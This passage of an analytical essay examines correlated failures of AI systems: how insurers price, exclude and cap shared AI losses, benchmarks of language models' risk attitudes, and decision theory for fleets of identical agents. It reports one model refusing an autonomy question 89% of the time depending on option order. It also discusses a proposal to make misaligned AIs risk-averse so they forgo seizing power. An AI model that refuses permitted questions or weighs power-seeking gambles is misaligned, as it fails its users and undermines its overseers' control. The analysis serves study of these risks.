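| 100 towns, each with a 1% chance of a disaster that hits every policy there | $100 million | $300 million | $30,000 |
| Three AI providers, each with a 1% chance of a failure that hits all its customers | $574 million | $3.2 billion | $323,000 |
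| One event in a hundred years hits every policy | $995 million | $9.9 billion | $990,000 |

With a larger pool of independent policies, the insurer needs even less capital per policy, only about $260 if there are a million. In the last row, it needs $990,000 per policy however many it sells. If investors want a return of 8% a year on that capital, the premium comes to about $89,000, compared with about $10,200 for independent claims. Few companies would pay $89,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

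Insurers already cover disasters like those in the second row, such as hurricanes, by spreading their policies over many places. They also pass some of the risk to reinsurers, which insure other insurers and can pool storms in Florida with earthquakes in Japan. But a flaw in a language model does not stay in one place, and there are few providers to spread the policies across. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that over 80% of AI deployments depend on just three. (Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells AI insurance.)

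### Different suppliers, similar failures

The third row of the table assumes that the three providers fail independently. In November 2026, the University of St. Gallen and Zurich Insurance Group questioned this kind of assumption in a study, *The AI Resilience Challenge*. According to Cueto's *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (2026), the researchers identified two ways AI losses can spread between companies, which they call concentration and correlation.

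Concentration means that many companies depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Buying from several suppliers does not necessarily prevent this, because their products may run on the same underlying model or cloud service (Business Quarter, *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience*, 2026). The researchers' example of a shared dependency is the global IT outage of 2024, which had nothing directly to do with AI but disabled about 8.5 million devices through a faulty update to cybersecurity software.

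The researchers use "correlation" to mean that systems with no common supplier make similar mistakes because they have similar training data, designs or decision rules. An insurer can look for concentration by asking its customers who supplies them, and who supplies those suppliers. Correlation is harder to find because the systems keep running while giving wrong answers. The pattern may emerge only when complaints, claims or lawsuits pile up at different companies, according to Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026). By then the insurer may have sold the same cover to many more customers.

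The study is better evidence of what insurers worry about than of how correlated AI failures are. The researchers interviewed 50 people, 36 of them Zurich executives, and did not estimate how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. The measurements of shared errors among language models from different companies support the concern more strongly.

The researchers think existing insurance can in principle cover losses that are limited and easy to explain. They think it is harder to cover failures that have a clear cause but hit many companies at once, and errors for which nobody can tell who is liable. They suggest that especially large systemic losses may need joint public and private schemes like those for terrorism and natural catastrophes.

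### Reasons other than correlation

Insurers would have reason to be careful even if AI failures were independent. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, whose members are insurance chief executives, compares generative AI with nine conditions that make a risk insurable. The conditions the report considers hardest to meet all concern the insurer's ability to predict and limit its losses.

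Insurers have few past claims to estimate from how often AI fails and what a failure costs. The data also age quickly. Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, so last year's claims may involve a very different product.

Customers also know more than the insurer about how they use AI. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 businesses, demand for cover was higher among those that had suffered severe AI failures. An insurer that charges everyone the same price could therefore attract the worst risks. The law is unsettled too, as courts and legislators are still working out when software counts as a product and what standard of care its users owe.

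Jia and colleagues warn that AI failures can spread quickly among an insurer's customers and lead to claims on several types of policy at once. They also complain that businesses use AI in too many different ways to form a large pool of similar risks. But that variety can also make losses less correlated. If one customer uses AI to draft contracts and another uses it to read scans, their claims are harder to price together but also less likely to arrive together, unless a flaw in a shared model causes both.

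Most of the other problems can be addressed one policy at a time. The German reinsurer Munich Re, for example, bases its prices on a model's error rate, which partly makes up for the lack of past claims. Some of its policies pay out when the AI fails, without a legal claim or a court ruling on who is liable. Insurers can also require audits to stop customers from neglecting safety once they have cover.

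Nothing comparable works for correlation, because every policy can look sound by itself. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re and Armilla, which sells AI insurance, made a similar point in a joint report quoted by Asia Insurance Review. They wrote that the usual tools for managing a portfolio, including analyses of past losses, "become unreliable indicators when applied to AI systemic risk".

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, separate these problems more sharply by judging several AI risks against six conditions of insurability, one of which is that losses are independent. Hallucination, where a model makes something up, met all six. So did model drift, where a model gets worse because the world no longer resembles its training data. The failure of a model that many companies use did not meet the conditions of independent losses, a limited maximum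 loss and an affordable premium.

That division is too neat, because the same type of error can be independent or correlated depending on its cause. A faulty update could make one model hallucinate more for every customer at the same time, as Leung and colleagues themselves point out when they discuss shared models. Drift can also affect many models at once if the world changes suddenly.

### What the exclusions reveal

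Many older policies neither promise to cover AI losses nor exclude them. Insurers call this silent cover, and Trout and colleagues report that it accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. If a widely used model failed, insurers might have to pay claims on policies they never priced for AI losses.

Insurers have faced a similar problem with cyberattacks. In 2017, the NotPetya attack led to claims on policies that did not mention cyberattacks. The insurance market Lloyd's of London later told its members to say clearly whether such policies covered cyberattacks.

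Some insurers have responded to AI by excluding its risks from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording, made generative AI exclusions available to US insurers for their general liability policies. Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with a list of 55 AI threats. They found that an exclusion from the US insurer W. R. Berkley applied to 39 of the threats, and exclusions for design professionals applied to 33. By their count, Verisk's exclusions applied to only three, but they noted that a broad reading of the wording could exclude many more.

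Not all insurers excluded AI risks in 2026. In June, Leung and colleagues described the expected spread of exclusions among the largest insurers as unsettled. Cueto cites an August Reuters report that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their cyber policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions.

The wording gives some clues to insurers' motives. An insurer worried only about correlated losses could exclude just the failures of upstream model providers, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. An exclusion for everything arising from AI also removes cover for isolated mistakes, such as one lawyer citing a nonexistent case. The exclusions for design professionals cite research on how often AI hallucinates, which is a worry about the number of errors, not whether they coincide. Leung and colleagues also point out that some insurers cover threats that others exclude, which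 means many exclusions reflect a business decision about an insurable risk.

Still, a broad exclusion is also the simplest protection against a shared failure that an insurer can't define in advance. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company, but could not readily price an AI provider's mistake that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, from the insurer Chubb, lists greater severity, correlation and uncertainty together as effects of AI on insured losses. The same exclusion can address all three concerns, so its wording alone doesn't show how much each one matters to the insurer.

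### Insurers that sell AI cover

Other insurers see a market. More than 90% of the businesses in the Geneva Association's survey wanted cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Jia and colleagues consider the two-thirds figure surprisingly high and advise caution, since respondents didn't have to act on their answers.

Leung and colleagues counted 14 products that explicitly cover some AI risks. Munich Re has insured against model drift since 2018. Armilla launched cover for hallucinations and other model errors in April 2025 with backing from Lloyd's, and the Chinese insurer PICC is testing cover for copyright claims over AI-generated content. The count is based on public marketing, so it does not show which claims these insurers would pay. Leung and colleagues found no product designed to absorb the combined losses of many insurers' customers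 when a shared model fails.

An insurer can cover isolated failures and still protect itself from a shared one by capping what it pays for any single event. Suppose the insurer with 10,000 policies caps its total payout for one provider's failure at $500 million. Even in the last row of the table, it would then need less than $500 million in capital instead of $9.9 billion. But if the failure hit every customer, each would get only $50,000 towards a $1 million loss and would bear the other 95% itself.

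*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, argues for a different response, in which insurers base cover and prices on how well a company manages its AI. This would reward careful companies and should reduce failures caused by one company's carelessness. It would do less about a flaw in a model that many companies use, because the careful ones would be exposed to it too, although those able to switch to another system or work without AI would lose less. If every insurer required the same safety standard, a gap in that standard could also cause many companies to fail together.

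Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer individual companies billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if the industry shares data on incidents and develops models of AI catastrophes. They also want governments to require companies to disclose severe AI incidents, and suggest regulators could set a date for ending silent cover. They think private insurers could pay for catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but governments would have to provide most of the cover for anything much larger.

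Waiting for such a catastrophe could be expensive. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers abruptly stopped covering terrorism, which halted large construction projects and grounded commercial aircraft until governments intervened. Trout and colleagues fear that insurers could stop covering AI in the same way.

Catastrophe bonds could provide some of the money. Investors who buy these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. For a storm, the bond can specify a wind speed. Leung and colleagues note that there is no agreed equivalent for AI. The length of a provider's outage would be a poor measure, because a day-long outage might do little harm, while a model that never went offline could give thousands of companies bad advice. Leung and colleagues also expect government support to come late, because no large correlated AI loss has yet pushed governments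 to act.

### What the lack of large claims can show

Like Waymo's crash record, a few years without such a loss cannot rule out a rare shared failure, so they don't show that insurers are exaggerating the correlation.

The capital rule makes this uncertainty especially important. If an event that hits every policy has a 0.6% chance of happening each year, an insurer that wants to survive 199 years in 200 has to hold capital for nearly its whole exposure, but if the chance is 0.4%, the rule requires no capital for the event. To be 95% confident that the chance was below 0.5%, an insurer would need about 600 years of records without such an event.

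A shared risk can even lower the capital requirement. Suppose the policies carry the same risk as the 100,000 machines in the earlier example, where a tenth of each machine's 1% risk came from a one-in-a-thousand flaw that hit them all. Claims in ordinary years are then slightly below average. The insurer therefore needs only about $16 million beyond expected claims, compared with $27 million if all claims were independent, even though it owes $10 billion when the flaw occurs, once in 1,000 years.

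The exclusions are weak evidence that AI failures are highly correlated, because an insurer that did not know whether they were would also have good reason to exclude them. Some insurers do sell AI cover, but they can cap their losses, so this is equally weak evidence against high correlation.

Prices would be more informative, because if an insurer charged a new customer more when many of its existing customers used the same model, the difference would show how much correlation it expected. Trout and colleagues recommend such a charge, and want insurers to track how much of their exposure depends on each provider. A cluster of small claims after a model update would also give insurers direct evidence of a shared flaw before it caused a large loss.

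## What attitude to risk suits systems that fail together

An insurer that fears a shared failure can cap its payout or turn the customer away, but a designer can't avoid giving a machine some attitude to risk. Any machine that chooses between safe and risky options has one, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

### How current models choose

Mikaelson and colleagues measured this attitude in language models. Their basic test gives a model a choice between a gamble, with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and a sure payment of between 5 and 15 tokens. The tokens are points in a made-up game. They put each of the eleven offers to the model 50 times and looked for the payment at which it switched from the gamble to the sure payment. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but because the offers go up in whole tokens, the measured switching point for a risk-neutral model is about 9.5.

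OpenAI's full-size models have moved towards that figure. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. They have also become more consistent. When the researchers repeated the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, its switching point typically varied by only 0.03 tokens, and rewording the question made hardly any difference.

Mikaelson and colleagues think both trends occur because newer models increasingly calculate the expected value and act on it. Older models could usually do the calculation too, but they more often let details of the scenario override it. Among replies in which the model chose the option with the higher expected value, the share in which it ignored the scenario altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

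| | Switching point when choosing for a person | Typical variation between repeats | Expected value given up when the gamble is worth $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral model | 9.5 | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 0.03 | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.10 | 0.002 | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.98 | 0.31 | about 15% |

Claude Opus 5 is the main exception. It was more cautious for a person than for itself (9.10) or for another AI (9.48), and more cautious in several realistic scenarios. It was also the least stable of the four models the researchers compared in detail, judging by the figures in their table, although they describe it in the text as the most stable. Its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to answer. In a scenario about how much autonomy an AI should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did.

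GPT-5.6 is not risk-neutral in every situation either. Like the other models in the table, it became more cautious as the sums of money grew, and it strongly preferred the safe choice when investing teachers' pensions.

Mikaelson and colleagues warn that choices between stated gambles may not predict what a model does as an agent. The test also has two gaps when applied to a fleet. All the gambles have even odds, so the results provide little evidence of how much weight a model gives to a 1% chance of disaster. Each question concerns a single gamble, so the model has no reason to think about other copies.

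The consistency still matters because if every copy of a model switches between accepting and refusing at the same point, they will all take a given gamble or all refuse it, whereas copies of a less consistent model would split on close calls. Identical choices do not by themselves make outcomes correlated. But a model that always follows its calculation depends entirely on the probabilities it uses, and if its copies all underestimate a danger, they will all take the same bad gamble.

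### Staying risk-neutral

Correlation doesn't change expected values, so a risk-neutral designer would program the cars to change lanes even if they shared a flaw. Changing lanes would then carry a 1% chance of 4,000 deaths, but it would kill 200 people on average, compared with 300 for staying in lane.

This assumes that 4,000 deaths at once are 20 times as bad as 200. They could be worse, for example because hospitals could not treat so many injured people, but a risk-neutral designer can include that extra harm in the calculation. Changing lanes would become the worse policy only if the 4,000 deaths were as bad as 14,000 scattered ones.

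The calculation also depends on the probability of the flaw, which is more worrying. If the flaw has a 3.6% chance instead of 1%, and the death tolls with and without it stay the same, the two policies are equally good. A company can hardly tell a 1% chance from a 4% chance for a flaw it has never seen. The risk-neutral designer can reply that this is a reason to improve the estimate, perhaps with a small trial, and that a cautious designer needs the estimate just as much. That seems right, but it means a risk-neutral designer still needs to study correlation.

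Zhao tries to persuade people who have no prior commitment to expected value. The argument has two steps. The first is the theorem described earlier, that nearly everyone prefers the option with the higher expected value for a long enough series of independent choices. The second is that each single choice should follow the policy one prefers for the whole series.

Zhao defends the second step in two ways. One is resolute choice, which means picking the best long-term plan and sticking to it even when another option seems better for a particular decision taken alone. The other is a form of rule consequentialism, on which people should follow the rule that would give the best prospects if everyone followed it.

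Both defences face objections. Zhao concedes that someone near the end of life may have too few decisions left for the argument from resolute choice to work. A person who cannot influence what others do may also ask why she should follow a rule designed for everyone. Zhao answers that if she wants others to follow the rule but exempts herself, she fails to treat them as equals.

A fleet designer settles all the choices with one design, so the designer is actually choosing a policy. This makes the most disputed step in Zhao's argument almost trivial.

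But the first step becomes much harder. Zhao imagines disease-control agencies around the world, each choosing between a risky response and a safe one. Their results may be close to independent if they work separately, but if they all rely on the same new vaccine, they are mostly taking one gamble together. A shared flaw also makes it harder to meet the theorem's condition that no single gamble may outweigh the rest, because whether the software has the flaw affects the total far more than anything that happens in a single street.

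Zhao's theorem assumes full independence, but the basic reasoning still works if the dependence is local, as with machines that share a power supply only within their own town. It also works if the risky policy does better even when the shared factor turns out badly, as with the boat that succeeds either 34% or 66% of the time. Otherwise, the designer has to be willing to gamble on the shared factor, and adding more copies won't make that gamble more attractive. The second step can then support caution, because if a designer prefers the safe policy for the whole series, each copy should choose the safe option.

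A defender of Zhao could reply that the fleet is itself only one gamble in a much larger series. Suppose society has many fleets like this one, each with its own 1% chance of a flaw, and the flaws are independent:

| Number of fleets | Chance that changing lanes kills more people in total than staying |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% |

Ten fleets are more likely than one to save no lives overall, because a flaw in any of them cancels the lives saved by all ten. With a thousand fleets, the flaws average out and Zhao's argument works again. But the argument needs hundreds of gambles of similar size with separate causes, which are hard to get if, as Trout and colleagues report, three companies supply most of the models.

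### Giving extra weight to the fleet's worst case

A designer who rejects risk neutrality needs some other way to rank policies. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, explains one called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from the worst possible outcome, which the gambler is sure to get at least, and adds each possible improvement, weighted according to the chance of getting it. For a gamble with two outcomes:

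Value = worst outcome + r(p) × improvement

Here p is the chance of getting the better outcome, and r is the person's risk function. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², an improvement with an 80% chance gets a weight of 64%, and one with a 30% chance gets 9%.

In Buchak's example, someone has a dull but secure job worth 4 units of utility and could join a start-up instead. The start-up has a 20% chance of being worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so a risk-neutral person would just prefer it. With r(p) = p², its value is:

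1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10

This person keeps the secure job. Under the p² weighting, a gamble's value is the average result of the worse of two independent tries, and under p⁴ it is the average result of the worst of four.

The same method can rank the two lane policies. If the cars always change lanes, the worst outcome is 4,000 deaths, and there is a 99% chance of about 3,838 fewer:

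With p²: −4,000 + 0.99² × 3,838 = −238

With p⁴: −4,000 + 0.99⁴ × 3,838 = −313

| Policy for 100,000 choices | Risk-neutral | p² | p⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| Always change lanes, independent crashes | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| Always change lanes, 1% chance of a shared flaw | −200 | −238 | −313 |

(These scores leave out the ordinary random variation around each total. Including it lowers the risk-weighted scores by 10 to 21 and does not change any ranking.)

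If crashes are independent, both weightings favour changing lanes. With the shared flaw, p² still favours changing lanes, but p⁴ favours staying. In effect, the 1% chance of the flaw gets a weight of 2% under p² and nearly 4% under p⁴. Staying becomes the better choice when that weight passes 3.6%, and a risk-neutral designer would switch to staying if the flaw's actual probability passed the same figure. People who disagree about how likely the flaw is can therefore differ as much over policy as people who disagree about attitudes to risk.

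The designer who uses p⁴ would still change lanes if there were only one choice to make. Both options then nearly always end with nobody hurt, so the weighting multiplies two small risks by about four and doesn't change which is smaller. Across the fleet, staying in lane is almost certain to kill about 300 people, so those deaths get no extra weight, but the rare flaw does. Thoma's drivers were cautious about one choice, and the aggregation argument implied that they should be bold about many. A shared flaw can make a designer bold about one choice and cautious about many, so a designer cannot find the right policy for a fleet by asking people about single emergencies.

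Buchak distinguishes attitudes to risk that are merely coherent from those that are also reasonable. Someone who never drives anywhere for fear of an accident may be coherent, but most people would think she gives too much weight to the worst case. Using p⁴ also seems unreasonable, because someone who does would rather save one person for certain than take an even chance of saving 15.

However, the risk function does not have to be a power of p. Someone could be almost risk-neutral about even chances and still give a 1% chance of disaster a weight of 4%. We cannot tell whether a person or a model does this from their choices about coin tosses, including those in Mikaelson and colleagues' benchmark.

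A stronger objection to caution about the fleet's total deaths is that it can make everyone less safe. Suppose the deaths fall at random on a million road users, each of whom has a 2 in 10,000 chance of dying if the cars change lanes and a 3 in 10,000 chance if they stay in lane. Correlation doesn't change these chances. All million people have reason to prefer the lower chance, whatever their attitudes to risk, but the cautious designer chooses the higher one for them.

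The designer could reply that people care about more than their own survival. They may think it especially bad for one town to lose many people on the same day, or fear that a disaster would end the use of cars that save lives. These are good reasons, but a risk-neutral designer can also count them as extra harms. After that, only a dislike of large death tolls as such remains, and this seems a weak reason to raise everyone's risk by half.

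The objection does depend on everyone being equally likely to be a victim. In Thoma's case, staying in lane endangers a person at the roadside and changing lanes endangers people in another car, so pedestrians and passengers could disagree. When Buchak extends her theory to how a society should share benefits, she similarly assumes that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Weithman argues in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) that this assumption is untenable.

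### Copies that care about the same total

So far, the designer has been the one who cares about the total. But the copies themselves might care about it. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to be risk-averse about money and other resources, so that even an AI with bad goals would prefer a small, reliable payment to a risky attempt to seize power. The proposal uses a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion:

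Utility = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, and α (0.01 in the main example) sets how cautious it is. An AI like this makes the same choices between gambles however rich it is. It is also one of the exceptions to Zhao's theorem. If it refuses a single play of a gamble, it will also refuse any number of independent repetitions. Forethought considers this an advantage, because the AI will not abandon its caution in response to arguments about long series or many copies.

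With linked gambles, one choice no longer predicts many. Suppose an AI with α = 0.01 can have $35 for certain or an even chance of $100. It values the gamble at about $38, so it gambles. Now suppose a hundred copies face this choice and each cares about their combined winnings:

| | Sure payments in total | Value of the gambles to the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 copies, separate tosses | $3,500 | $3,799 |
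| 100 copies, one toss decides all | $3,500 | $69 |
| 2 copies, one toss decides both | $70 | $57 |

The copies gamble if each has a separate toss, but prefer the sure payments if even two of them share one. Copies that cared only about their own winnings would gamble in every case.

If copies of an AI face linked gambles, trainers need to know whether each copy counts the others' resources as its own. Forethought says that trainers need not know this, because independent background risks do not affect an AI's choices, but that reasoning applies only to independent gambles. When the gambles are linked, a test of one copy would show that it is willing to take the gamble, but not that a group of copies might all refuse it.

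### Following each user's attitude

A designer could avoid choosing an attitude to risk by letting each user decide. For users whose attitude is unknown, the designer could follow Buchak's principle and assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote her example of a carpool driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late. Buchak infers that a choice made for a group should follow the attitude of its most cautious reasonable member. Buchak (2026) has since argued that taking risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among several people.

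Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. A financial planner who is more cautious than the client makes both a loss and a comfortable retirement less likely. They cite model portfolios in which $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to about $390,000 with a conservative mix and $892,000 with an aggressive one, with maximum losses of 14% and 44% respectively. Giving the conservative mix to a client who would have accepted the risk is not obviously a less harmful mistake than the reverse.

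The seat-belt example is also a poor guide to the lane case, where the cautious option does more than cause a delay. A car that stays in its lane is three times as likely to kill someone.

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxy agents, such as an assistant that sends emails in the user's name, from off-the-shelf tools. If the user's attitude to risk is known, the case for copying it is strongest for proxy agents. It is weaker for off-the-shelf tools, because people mainly care about the tools' results. One compromise Clatterbuck and colleagues describe is deference with guardrails, in which the machine copies its user's attitude unless that attitude is unreasonable.

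Neither model takes much account of correlation, which is reasonable for a user who bears her own risk. If 10,000 people's assistants all buy the same fund, each person's chance of losing money is usually the same whether or not the other 9,999 lose too. But if the fund falls, a government may have to help all 10,000 at once, and their individual attitudes to risk don't reflect that.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also suggest that AI agents could make risk aversion less sensible, because they allow many more trials of important choices. Their example is a version of Samuelson's bet that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. (They put the average gain at $250 a bet, but it is $125.)

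If the bets are independent, the chance of losing money over a hundred of them is about 7%. At a correlation of 0.1, the chance is about 33%, and it is still about 33% over a million bets. The remark is therefore right about agents whose results are nearly independent but misleading about agents that share a flaw. Soon afterwards, Clatterbuck and colleagues mention that automated systems are often correlated, citing sudden crashes in financial markets, but they do not apply this to their own example.

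Letting users choose might seem to solve the problem in another way, since people with different attitudes would choose different settings and the cars would no longer all do the same thing. Suppose half the owners in the lane case choose the setting that stays:

| Setting | Expected deaths | Deaths if the flaw affects only lane changes | Deaths if the flaw affects both manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|
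| All change lanes | 200 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Half change, half stay | 250 | 2,150 | 5,000 |
| All stay | 300 | 300 | 6,000 |

If the flaw affects only lane changes, the mixed fleet has a smaller disaster because fewer cars change lanes. Those that do are as correlated as before, since every car runs the same faulty software whatever its setting. With p⁴, the mixed fleet scores −306, exactly halfway between the other two, so mixing the settings adds no diversification benefit. If the flaw affects both manoeuvres, as in the earlier variation, the mixed fleet does worse than one in which every car changes lanes.

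The biggest problem with following users' attitudes on the road is that the danger falls on other people. In Thoma's case the passenger is safe either way, so the owner's setting determines how much risk to impose on a pedestrian and two people in another car, none of whom chose it. Human drivers already make such decisions for others, but traffic law limits how they may do so, and Clatterbuck and colleagues compare their guardrails to these limits. There is a good case for wide limits when the user bears most of the risk, as with savings. But if strangers bear it, the limits would have to be so narrow that the regulator would in practice be choosing the attitude.
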